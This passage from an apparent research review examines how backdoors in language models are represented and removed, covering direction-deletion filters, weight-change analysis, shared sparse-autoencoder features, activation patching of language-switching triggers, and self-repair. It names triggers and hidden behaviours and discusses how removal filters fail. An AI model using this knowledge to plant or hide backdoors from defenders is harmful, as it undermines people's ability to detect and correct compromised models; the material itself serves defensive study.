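| Fake key in code | Nonsense word | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fake key in code | Year | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Before the edit, every rate was at least 97.5%. (Zero successes in 200 prompts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.) Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average.

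Fine-tuning the model to respond normally to triggered prompts requires the same knowledge of the trigger, but it left a mean ASR of about 29% on both models, nearly all of it from the code backdoors. The comparison favors NEEDLE on those backdoors because its directions for them came from coding prompts, while the fine-tuning examples were general instructions.

NEEDLE deletes a separate direction in each of the 23 edited layers, and these could together span up to 23 dimensions. It also protects the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so the cleanest evidence on rank comes from a plain version that only deletes the backdoor direction. When Kim and colleagues tried this version on the insult backdoor with the nonsense word, the ASR fell from 100% to 5.5% on Gemma and 2.5% on Qwen.

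They measured behavior but did not train new probes after the edit. The behavior evidently depended on the deleted directions, but the models may still encode the trigger in other directions.

### Poor aim can look like redundancy

The plain version also shows how easily a defender could mistake a badly aimed filter for a redundant backdoor. Kim and colleagues repeated it with directions that they had estimated at other token positions:

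| Where they estimated the direction | ASR on Gemma | ASR on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 100% | 9.0% |
| First token of the response | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| All tokens of the response | 5.5% | 2.5% |

Every edit removed one direction from each of the same layers, so the differences in effect come from which direction was removed, not how many. A defender who had tried only the direction from the last prompt token on Gemma would have seen no effect and might have concluded that the backdoor was spread over many directions.

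However, because the averages are taken over the response, the difference between the triggered and ordinary averages for the insult and code backdoors reflects the hidden behavior as well as the trigger. The triggered responses contain the insult or the key, while the ordinary ones are normal responses. When the researchers translated the directions into the words they most promote, the insult direction gave "stupid" and "idiot" and the code direction gave "KEY" and "SECRET", along with fragments of the trigger such as "Bad" and "MAGIC".

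So the edit may work partly by blocking the behavior near the output. The trigger signal could occupy many directions in earlier layers and still have to pass through one that promotes "stupid". The edit is equally useful to a defender either way, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence about how the model encodes the trigger.

### When the hidden behavior is a refusal

For the refusal backdoors, Kim and colleagues used the same response text in both averages, so the difference between the averages came from the trigger alone. These backdoors were the hardest to remove, probably because they overlap with ordinary refusals. On Qwen, they account for nine tenths of the remaining attack success rate.

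Ordinary refusals themselves occupy more than one direction. The researchers estimated a main refusal direction and three further ones from pairs of refused and answered harmful requests. They then deleted these at a single middle layer and counted how often the model still refused 128 harmful requests that it had previously refused:

| Deleted directions | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 96.1% |
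| Main refusal direction | 48.4% | 69.5% |
| All four | 18.0% | 43.8% |
| Random changes of the same size as for all four | 56.3% to 81.3% | 72.7% to 81.3% |

A filter that doesn't protect this subspace can make a model less safe. On Gemma, simply deleting the insult direction raised the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful response by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting only the main refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, and the full method, which protects all four directions, reduced it to 5.8.

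The more a backdoor direction overlaps with the refusal subspace, the harder it is to remove the backdoor while protecting refusal. At rank four, the insult direction's cosine with the refusal subspace averages 0.40 on Gemma and 0.59 on Qwen. The average for the refusal backdoor is 0.62 on Gemma, but for Qwen the paper gives 0.86 in one appendix and 0.73 in another. By the formula for oblique projections, an edit that removes the backdoor direction and leaves the refusal subspace intact must amplify some inputs at least 1.46 times if the cosine is 0.73, or 1.96 times if it is 0.86.

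A two-dimensional example shows what goes wrong with NEEDLE's main edit. Let the refusal direction be (1, 0) and the backdoor direction be (0.6, 0.8). The edit keeps the first number and changes the second so that nothing remains along the backdoor direction. An ordinary refusal, (1, 0), becomes (1, −0.75), which is still a full-strength refusal when measured by the first number. But the trigger's own shift, (0.6, 0.8), becomes (0.6, −0.45), which still adds 0.6 to the refusal reading.

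This remainder may do little if the hidden behavior is an insult, but if it is a refusal, the remainder pushes the model toward refusing. NEEDLE therefore has a second step, which adjusts the weights so that triggered prompts get roughly the same refusal readings as they would without the trigger. This step was enough for one refusal backdoor on Gemma, but one on Qwen still had an ASR of 15.5%.

The remaining refusals therefore look more like the result of a compromise than evidence of spare copies. Fine-tuning on triggered prompts, which involved no such compromise, cut the refusal rate to 0.5% for all four refusal backdoors, but the rate of harmful responses rose by 12 to 19 percentage points.

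### Low-rank changes in the weights

Another way to estimate a backdoor's rank is to compare a model's weights before and after poisoning. *ProjLens* (2026) does this for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that accepts images. In this model, a small two-layer network called the projector converts image features into vectors that the language model takes as input. *ProjLens* trains only the projector to plant four backdoors, each with a visual trigger such as noise or a colored patch.

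They split the change in each weight matrix into rank-one components with singular value decomposition. Each component reads one direction of the input and writes to one direction of the output, and the decomposition orders them by size. The change looked spread out, with the largest component holding about 20% of the variation for three of the backdoors and less than half for the fourth.

Yet removing that one component was sometimes enough to suppress the backdoor. The refusal backdoor's trigger cut the model's accuracy on questions about images to 6.0%. Removing the largest component of the change to the second matrix raised it to 65.6%, close to the 66.7% that the model achieved on clean images. With a jailbreak backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests, removing the largest component of the change to the first matrix raised the share of harmless responses from 28.9%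 to 86.9%.

The other two backdoors were harder to remove. One made the model describe the wrong image, and removing up to five components of the change to either matrix raised its caption score from 0.18 to at most 0.42, compared with 0.95 on clean images. The other appended a fixed sentence to captions, and its score rose only from 0.37 to at most 0.42.

Rebuilding a backdoor took more components than breaking it. When the researchers added only the largest component of the refusal backdoor's weight change to a clean projector, the ASR was 0%. With the three largest components for both matrices, it was 75.4%. So the number of directions a backdoor uses can depend on whether we count those needed to rebuild it or those needed to break it. The smaller number matters to a defender, who needs to remove only something the behavior can't do without.

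The activations were simpler than the weights, because training had shifted nearly all image tokens along almost the same direction, whether or not the image contained a trigger. The trigger changed only how far they moved. The shift also raised the average probability of the refusal sentence on clean images from 13% to 51%. The researchers found no neurons that responded only to the trigger, which is consistent with one direction spread over many neurons. A projection filter can remove such a direction.

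These results concern one image component, and this kind of repair requires a clean copy of the weights. But the results show that a diffuse weight change is poor evidence that the signal is redundant.

### Directions borrowed from another backdoor

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that several backdoors share. They ran the same triggered prompts through clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split the activations into directions, called features. They then ranked the features by how much their average strength differed between the clean and backdoored versions.

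Three backdoors supplied the features: a jailbreak, one that prints "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one that locks the model unless the user gives a password. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of them. To test each feature, the researchers subtracted a multiple of its direction from the activations on triggered prompts. For comparison, they took a difference-in-means direction from a single backdoor and applied it to the others in the same way. The table shows how much each approach reduced the ASR:

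| Backdoor | Borrowed difference in means | Best of the five SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 79.8% | 98% |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 62.0% | 100% |
| Refusal | 77.0% | 100% |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a country | 39.4% | 81% |
| Wrong sentiment label, from fine-tuning | 0.0% | 96% |
| Wrong sentiment label, from weight editing | 1.9% | 42% |

(The password backdoor is missing because its trigger restores normal behavior, which leaves no attack to suppress.)

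The zeros for sentiment are compatible with the results of Kim and colleagues because the two experiments test different things. Kim and colleagues estimated each backdoor's own direction and found that deleting it usually stopped that backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues took a direction from one backdoor and tested whether another backdoor also uses it.

Two backdoors can fail the second test even if each occupies exactly one direction. If their directions had a cosine of 0.2, deleting one would remove only 0.2², or 4%, of the other's signal. A failed transfer therefore doesn't show that either backdoor needs many directions. Testing that would require estimating the sentiment backdoors' own directions and deleting them.

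The SAE result suggests that the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor is low-rank. Subtracting a single feature's direction cut its ASR by 96%, so one direction could control it, though not the borrowed one. The weight-edited version, made by changing the weights directly instead of training on poisoned examples, is harder to interpret. No feature cut its ASR by more than 42%, so it may use several directions, or one that none of the five features captures.

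The SAE column also has an advantage because each entry is the best of five attempts, while the difference in means was tried only once. The best feature varied by backdoor. The feature that completely stopped the refusal backdoor had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, and the feature that worked on the sentiment backdoor reduced the "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" backdoor by only 8%.

None of the five features controlled a different kind of backdoor. Its training examples associated the year 2027 with Israel, and the model then favored Israel when answering unrelated questions that mentioned 2027. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content, controlled that bias. So backdoors with different behaviors share some directions, but deleting any one direction would not remove them all.

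Mahmoud and colleagues got similar results with a classifier based on the shared signal. They trained it to detect the jailbreak trigger from ten SAE features, then tested it on the other backdoors without retraining. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, compared with 0.47 to 0.67 for the borrowed difference in means.

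The classifier averaged 0.78 on Qwen3-8B, but this average includes the jailbreak backdoor it was trained on and leaves out the weight-edited one, on which it scored 0.52. Over the six backdoors it had not seen, it averaged 0.72, which is well above chance but too low for a defender to rely on.

The researchers also removed the shared features' directions while a model was learning a backdoor. On Qwen3-8B, the jailbreak backdoor's ASR after training was 3%, compared with 95% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the sentiment backdoor's was 8.6%, compared with 100%. The model had thousands of other dimensions in which to learn the same behavior, but it mostly failed to do so in one pass over the data.

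Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, and on Gemma-3-4B the attack success rate for unsafe country-specific advice fell only from 32% to 29%. The check for side effects was weak on the two largest Qwen models because they scored about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test with or without the intervention, which is no better than guessing.

### Many triggers, one direction

A backdoor can respond to many different inputs without using many directions. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted jailbreak backdoors in two 7-billion-parameter models and then tried pieces of the triggers on 50 harmful requests:

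| Trigger text | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (original) | 70% | 50% |
| Bad | 34% | 26% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

Li and colleagues also moved the triggers within the prompt. On Llama, a trigger that states the current year worked about equally well at the start and at the end, with an ASR of 66% and 64%. But the ASR for the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" fell from 66% at the start to 18% at the end. They overstate these results when they conclude that neither the exact form nor the position of a trigger matters much. Training on harmful requests can also weaken refusals in general, so some responses to the shortest fragments may have had little to do with the trigger.

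Weakening 0.1% of the neurons later cut the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 95%. This shows that a small part of the network was critical, but it doesn't establish the backdoor's rank, the number of directions it occupies, because many neurons can write to one direction and a few can write to several.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) linked different triggers in image classifiers to an internal direction, estimated as the difference between the mean features of triggered and clean images at an internal layer. In one classifier, moving the features of 100 clean images along this direction was enough to produce the backdoor behavior. The average probability of the attacker's chosen class rose from 7% to nearly 100% by the time the features had moved as far as the real trigger would have moved them.

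Next, they searched for alternative triggers, which are small image changes that look different from the original trigger but lead to the same class. These triggers worked on 63% to 100% of images, depending on the dataset, classifier and backdoor, and often kept working after a repair. One repair method reduced the original trigger's success rate to 7–10%, about chance, while the alternatives still succeeded 63% to 85% of the time. The repair had apparently broken the link between the original trigger and the direction without removing the direction's influence on the output.

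The experiment's design favored convergence on one direction, because the search rewarded changes that moved the features that way. A search without this reward also found changes that made the classifier assign up to 100% of images in the easiest dataset to the chosen class. But classifiers without backdoors are vulnerable to such changes too, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a successful change may exploit a weakness unrelated to the backdoor.

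If many triggers converge on one direction, deleting it should also stop triggers the defender has never seen. Abad and colleagues recommend defenses that target the direction, but the repairs they tested used retraining rather than a projection filter.

### How ordinary training may keep the rank low

Both Kim and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues planted most of their backdoors with low-rank adapters, a cheap form of fine-tuning. An adapter leaves the original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

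W + BA

In both studies the product had rank 8, so the adapter could change a matrix's output along at most eight directions for a given set of inputs and weights. The backdoor as a whole could use more than eight, because every layer had several adapters, and an adapter that changes what a layer reads can also change what it writes along directions already available in W. Still, training with adapters could favor compact backdoors.

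Kim and colleagues tested whether low-rank adapters explain this result by training all the weights instead. NEEDLE still reduced the ASR from 100% to 5.0% on Gemma and 2.0% on Qwen, so the adapters are not the whole explanation. The result also held at three times the original model size. On a 12-billion-parameter Gemma with an adapter, NEEDLE reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.5%. But all three tests used the insult backdoor with the nonsense word, which was among the easier cases in the main experiment, and 12 billion parameters is still small for a language model.

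A more serious limitation is that training on poisoned examples does little to favor redundant encoding. This training lowers the loss by making the hidden behavior more likely after the trigger, and once one direction does this reliably, a second copy would lower the loss very little. An attacker who expected a filter might train differently, and Kim and colleagues note that they did not test attacks designed to evade this kind of removal.

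Model design may also matter. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) studied a backdoor in a model that reasons in hidden states instead of text. Parekh found that no single attention head mattered much. A linear probe could detect the trigger almost perfectly, but deleting one estimated direction did not stop the behavior.

Most of the language-model backdoors in these tests also came from short fine-tuning runs with a high share of poisoned examples, between 17% and 50% in the main experiments of Kim and colleagues. The Gaperon triggers entered during pretraining, as a tiny fraction of the text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that they reuse attention heads that normally process language. A filter aimed at such a trigger could run into the same problem as with refusals, because the direction it deletes may overlap with directions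 the model needs to write ordinary French or German.

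## Where in the network does the trigger signal travel?

The language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models are spread over several tokens, and many attention heads help combine them. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the combined signal then collects at a single token position and stays there until the last layer turns it into French. The backdoor can therefore look distributed or narrow depending on where a researcher measures it, and whether a filter works may depend on where the defender places it. A team at Inria, a French public research institute, traced the signal's route in three studies in 2026.

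The triggers work at every model size. According to *Gaperon*, the French trigger switches the language 91.2% of the time in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and 99.3% in the largest (24 billion). The German trigger is almost as reliable.

### Copying activations between runs

All three studies build on activation patching, which means running a model on one input while overwriting part of its internal state with activations saved from another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If we copy some activations from "The Louvre is in" into the Colosseum run and the answer shifts toward "Paris", those activations carry information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so the test does not single out the parts of the model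 that handle English or grammar.

Researchers can patch a trigger in two ways:

- **Restoring.** They spoil the trigger, then copy in activations from a run with the real one. If the switch to French returns, the copied part was sufficient.
- **Corrupting.** They keep the real trigger, then copy in activations from a run with a spoiled one. If the switch fails, the overwritten part was necessary.

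The two tests can disagree. Suppose one head brings in half of the trigger, another brings in the rest, and a later layer needs both. Restoring either head alone has no effect, while corrupting either one stops the switch. If each head instead carries the whole signal and one is enough, restoring either one causes the switch and corrupting either one has no effect. A researcher who only corrupts components one at a time can therefore overlook spare copies of the signal.

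### Early formation and ordinary language heads

Lasnier and colleagues applied the restoring test to all three model sizes, using 1,000 English passages. They spoiled the trigger by replacing it with fake triggers that had the same number of tokens in each word. They then measured how much each patch raised the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation.

The trigger's effect collected at its last token within the first 7.5% to 25% of the network's depth. In the 24-billion-parameter model this took four to seven layers, about as many as in the smaller models. The one exception was the German signal in the smallest model, which first formed at the end of the trigger's first word and reached the last token only around layer 12.

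Lasnier and colleagues also ranked attention heads by their effect and kept the top ten for each trigger. For comparison, they listed the ten heads that matter most when the preceding text is in French instead of English, with no trigger present. The trigger lists shared three to six of their ten heads with this list, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when measured as shared heads divided by all distinct heads. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

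Many of the same heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the poisoning probably didn't create them. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers reuse the model's ordinary language components. But some overlap was likely, because heads score highly on both lists if they make a French or German token more probable. Even a backdoor with its own way of recognizing the trigger would need something to produce the French output. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads on the trigger lists are mostly in the upper third of the network, well past the layers where the signal forms.

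Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder for the models to predict at all three sizes, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that extensive training on French gave these models other pathways that can compensate. These pathways would be backup components, but the researchers did not identify any.

### Many heads, one position

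Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. They placed it at the end of 100 English prompts and measured the model's preference for French, which is the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. They reported the effect of restoring a component as a percentage:

recovery = 100 × (patched − corrupted) / (triggered − corrupted)

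The median preference was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with random noise in its place. A patch that raised the preference to 2.3 would therefore have a recovery of 50%.

Restoring all nine trigger tokens gave close to 100% recovery from the first layer. Restoring only the last token gave low recovery at first, but recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5 and leveled off by about layer 7. Attention heads must have brought information from the other eight tokens to the last one over these layers. No single head stood out among the 128 in layers 3 to 6. The best one recovered 2% to 3%, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%.

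These percentages probably understate what some heads contribute. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which GPT-2 must identify which of two people receives an object. Some heads had almost no effect when restored alone, because they mattered only while other heads were also active. If the Gaperon heads each bring in a piece of the trigger, restoring one head alone would understate its contribution in the same way. The composition seems to involve many heads, but a head with 3% recovery could still be essential.

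The word-order experiments fit the idea of separate pieces. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders of its three words, and 69.8% of the time in the sixth, which fully reversed them. But when the researchers scrambled all nine tokens across the words, only 12% of prompts favored French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word and then add the words' contributions at the last token. Word order would then matter little, because a sum is the same in any order.

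Next, they corrupted the last token's state at one layer at a time, which eliminated the preference for French whichever layer they chose. Random noise may exaggerate this result, since it made the model produce garbage in six of the ten outputs they inspected. They therefore repeated the test at layers 5, 15 and 31 with common English words in place of the trigger, and still removed about 95% of the trigger's effect. From layer 28 onward, corrupting any of the other eight trigger tokens made little difference.

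Kulumba and colleagues call this a serial bottleneck and conclude that no parallel route runs through other positions. The layer 15 result is good evidence for this, because later attention heads could still have retrieved the signal from the earlier trigger tokens but evidently did not. The layer 31 result is much less informative, because the model always computes the next token from the final position.

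In another of their experiments, preventing attention to the trigger tokens in only the last few layers had no effect, but the signal gradually weakened as they extended the blocking back to layer 17. Some heads may therefore still use those tokens well after layer 7. The blocked tokens appear to include the last trigger token, so this doesn't establish a second route.

The bottleneck may also be partly due to the test. The researchers always put the trigger at the end of the prompt and measured only the first token after it. As the model writes, each new position can attend to the trigger and to any French already generated. A defender who filtered only the last trigger token might stop the model from starting in French but miss a switch to French a few words later.

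A signal can pass through a bottleneck at one position without having a low rank. The state at that position has 4,096 numbers, and the patches replaced all of them at once.

### A signal that French probes miss

Kulumba and colleagues found no MLP between about layers 8 and 30 that helped to build the signal, but corrupting the last token's state at any of these layers removed it, so the signal was apparently just passing through. The only notable contribution came from the attention heads in layer 17. Restoring them recovered 22%, though this varied widely between prompts, and switching them off did not reliably stop the trigger. The MLP in layer 31 then converted the signal into a preference for French tokens, and restoring it recovered 62%.

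The probes for French described earlier recognized natural French at every layer. But on triggered prompts, their predicted probability of French was near zero from layer 17 to layer 26 and rose to about 1 only at the last layer. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's language direction.

The evidence for exact orthogonality is weak. To find the language direction, the researchers subtracted the state for an English sentence from the state for its French translation, in 30 pairs. The 30 differences pointed the same way only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes failed to detect the trigger, there was no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The probes were trained on the same small number of sentence pairs, and 60 examples in 4,096 dimensions can usually be separated along many directions. A probe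 trained on other sentences might have used a direction that overlaps more with the trigger signal.

A probe may also classify a triggered prompt as English simply because the prompt consists of English text and three Latin words, and the French hasn't started yet. A signal to switch to French next need not resemble the model's state when it is already processing French.

### Features that detect and features that control

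Since patching replaces a whole state, it can't show which directions within the state matter. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for these directions with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, the output of a layer's attention heads, and the output of its MLP.

To find features that detect the trigger, they compared activity at the last token of 5,000 triggered prompts with activity on ordinary training text and on requests to translate into French or German. The translation requests help rule out features that respond whenever French or German is about to appear. They scored each feature with F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector. F1 combines the share of a feature's activity that comes from triggered prompts with the share of triggered prompts on which it is active.

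They then tested whether the features control the behavior. In the ablation test, they zeroed up to ten of the best detectors and counted how many of 100 triggered prompts still led to the target language. In the steering test, they added one feature's direction to 100 prompts without a trigger and counted how many then led to the target language.

The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. The autoencoders were trained on text in which about 1% of examples contained a trigger.

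| Trigger | Site | Best F1 | Prompts switched by steering | Drop in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

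All three sites contained perfect detectors, but only features in the residual stream gave useful control. Figures in the same row can come from different autoencoders, but one autoencoder produced nearly all the strongest results. In that autoencoder, ablation cut switching from 82% to 3% for French and from 92% to 0% for German.

The route that Kulumba and colleagues mapped helps explain why the attention and MLP features failed. By layer 15, the residual stream already contains the trigger signal. That layer's attention heads and MLP can respond to the signal by adding output that reliably accompanies it, but removing this output leaves the original signal in the stream.

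Such features make the trigger decodable without being causal themselves. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that a direction can also carry decodable information without being causal when no later component responds to changes along it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, similarly found that features in Gemma 2 models without backdoors rarely scored high on both detection and control. One feature was active on the word "primary", but strengthening it had no useful effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school". Another promoted the word "hair", and strengthening it produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

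### How narrow is the channel?

Most of the effect of the successful ablations came from one feature. In the runs used for the residual-stream figures, ablating the best single feature reduced switching by 67 points for French and 90 points for German, while ablating the whole set reduced it by 79 and 92 points. This suggests that the signal occupies very few directions at layer 15, even though many heads helped produce it.

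But the test differs from a projection filter because Antoun and colleagues replaced the original state with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, minus the chosen features. The most successful autoencoders were trained with a target of only one active feature per token, so they may have discarded much of the state before the ablation began. The result shows that a very simple reconstruction can carry the signal and that the switch then depends on one feature. A projection filter that deletes the same direction from an intact state might not stop the switch, because other copies of the signal might remain.

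Some autoencoder reconstructions lost the trigger signal even when no features were removed. Two residual-stream autoencoders with a target of five active features per token each contained a perfect detector for the French trigger, but none of the triggered prompts switched to French when the reconstructions replaced the real states. Reconstructions from two autoencoders trained without triggers reduced switching to 16% for French and 0% for German. Antoun and colleagues excluded such cases because there was too little switching left for an ablation to reduce. An autoencoder used this way resembles a bottleneck filter, but the switching rate doesn't measure how much other information the reconstruction loses.

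Removing the German trigger's features stopped the model from switching to German, but adding them to clean prompts almost never caused a switch. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1% of the training text, so the model may be harder to push into German. However, one autoencoder trained without triggers contained a feature at the same layer that switched the model to German on 93% of clean prompts. A single direction can therefore induce German, and the features that detected the trigger may not have included that direction.

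The French and German triggers also share some of their representation. In the autoencoder with the strongest results, the same feature was the best detector for both. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 27 layers had strong detectors, and 13 of those layers had at least one that worked for both triggers. Something else must then determine which language follows. In the smallest model, ten layers had strong detectors, but none of those detectors worked for both triggers.

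At the end of the network, the features mostly reflected an output language that earlier computation had already determined. After layer 31, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but also on so much other text that its F1 was only 0.32. Steering with the top features switched the output language on at most 3% of prompts, and ablating them changed the rate of French only slightly, from 71% to 77%.

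Antoun and colleagues also tried the largest model, with 24 billion parameters, but the autoencoders did not train reliably, so there is no comparable evidence on whether the channel is equally narrow there.

### Where to put a filter

A defender who notices that a model sometimes switches to French, but doesn't know why, could build a difference-in-means filter from ordinary French and English text. In the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, this filter would probably miss most of the trigger signal, which seems to overlap little with the French direction there. None of the three studies tried this filter, so the prediction is based on the probe results and has the same limitations.

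A filter for French might work better at the last layer, where the trigger signal turns into an ordinary preference for French. But the model needs the same preference to write French when a user asks for it. Corrupting the final position, a cruder intervention, sometimes produced nonsense, and Kulumba and colleagues did not measure how much it harmed the model's French in general.

A defender who knows the trigger can do better by comparing prompts that contain it with prompts that contain fake triggers of the same length, as Lasnier and colleagues did. If the comparison prompts had no trigger at all, the difference would also include the effect of three out-of-place Latin words. The defender should measure the difference at the last trigger token, after the heads have combined the signal at around layer 7 and well before the last layer. A filter there would act on the heads' combined output,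 so the defender would not need to find and edit each head. The filter should also cover every later position, in case the model attends to the trigger again while generating text.

The right token position to measure will differ between backdoors. For the insult backdoor on Gemma, the last token of the prompt was the wrong one. Even within Gaperon, the signal's detailed route is known only for the French trigger, because Kulumba and colleagues' patching results for the German trigger were too noisy to interpret.

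## Does the network restore what a filter removes?

Language models often compensate when a researcher removes one of their parts. If an attention head stops contributing to an answer, later heads and MLPs may change their contributions so that the answer's score falls less than expected. Ordinary training therefore creates some redundancy. But most experiments on this effect removed a component's output, while a filter removes a signal from the residual stream. The results may not apply to filters, because later layers can rebuild a filtered signal only from information the filter left in place.

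### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family recalls facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer's attention heads with output from other prompts, then compared the drop in the score of the model's top answer with the layer's direct contribution to that score.

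When a middle layer's output was replaced, the top answer's score fell much less than that layer's direct contribution suggested, because changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop. In one example, replacing the output of layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute more. Compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where nearly all of it came from MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score and now lowered it less. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused this compensation, but this model was trained without dropout.

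In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score minus the drop in that score when the head's output is replaced. If a head contributes 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after the replacement.

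Part of this repair comes from normalization. Before a model turns its final state into scores, it divides the state by a number proportional to the state's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the state, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left gets larger. Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and removing the head causes normalization to enlarge the rest by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this effect, a figure they treat as a rough guide. Normalization can't restore a trigger signal that a filter has completely removed, but it can slightly strengthen whatever the filter missed.

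Another part of the repair comes from neurons that counteract an earlier component. Suppose a head raises a token's score by 1, and a later neuron responds by lowering the score by 0.7. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron no longer receives the input that triggered it, so its −0.7 disappears too. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often produce much of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases.

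In this example, the self-repair is 0.7, because the head contributed 1 and the score fell by only 0.3. Yet none of the head's signal is left. If the opposing neuron were replaced with a backup head that contributes nothing at first and 0.7 once the main head is gone, the score would again fall by 0.3 and the self-repair would again be 0.7, but most of the signal would survive. Only the backup head would be a problem for a defender, because when a neuron opposes a trigger signal in fixed proportion, a filter that removes half of the signal also removes half of its net effect.

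### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent self-repair mostly reflects opposition that was already there. It also shows that the amount of repair depends on how researchers ablate a component, that is, how they remove or replace its activity.

They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, so these core neurons had one natural value for each version. Setting a core neuron to some value v then amounts to a dose

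λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint of the two natural values and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own. At λ = 1 the neuron is unchanged, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value.

Suppose the neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m is 2 and Δ is −2. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which does more than remove its signal because it pushes the neuron well past its value on the false statement. Setting it to its average over equal numbers of true and false statements gives a dose of about 0. Using its value from a random prompt gives a dose that depends on the prompt. Studies that use different methods can therefore measure different amounts of repair in the same model.

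Ahmad and colleagues then measured how 81 later directions contributed to the verdict at several doses. Within the range of natural values, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

The slope γ reliably differed from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of these, which makes them counterweights to the core neurons. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, the line is about −1.79 − 1.16λ. This neuron lowers the right answer's score by 2.95 in the intact model (λ = 1) and by 1.79 when the core neurons carry no signal (λ = 0). Someone who measured only the change would see an improvement of 1.16 and might call the neuron a backup, even though it still lowers the right answer's score.

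Lines fitted to these components' contributions at three doses predicted their contributions at two doses in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is evidence against a backup that switches on only after damage, which would contribute a constant amount until the core signal became weak enough, then rise. The same components also responded in versions of the models from before instruction training, so instruction training did not create the effect.

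The finding that scores fall by less than a component's direct contribution still stands, and so does the role of normalization. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked, but they swapped values instead of deleting them, and swapping need not shorten the state. They also studied only one task and chose the 81 directions for weights that pointed to words about truth or falsity, so the share of counterweights may be different for other tasks or directions.

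A projection filter also delivers a dose. In the three-number example from the beginning, the trigger raised the average of the numbers from 2 to 5, and the filter set it to 0. By the same formula, the dose is about −2.3. The filter still hides the trigger, because it sets the average to 0 on ordinary prompts too. But later components then receive a value outside their normal range, which could be one reason filters damage ordinary text. Setting the average to its ordinary value of 2 would hide the trigger equally well.

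### Backups that preserve the signal

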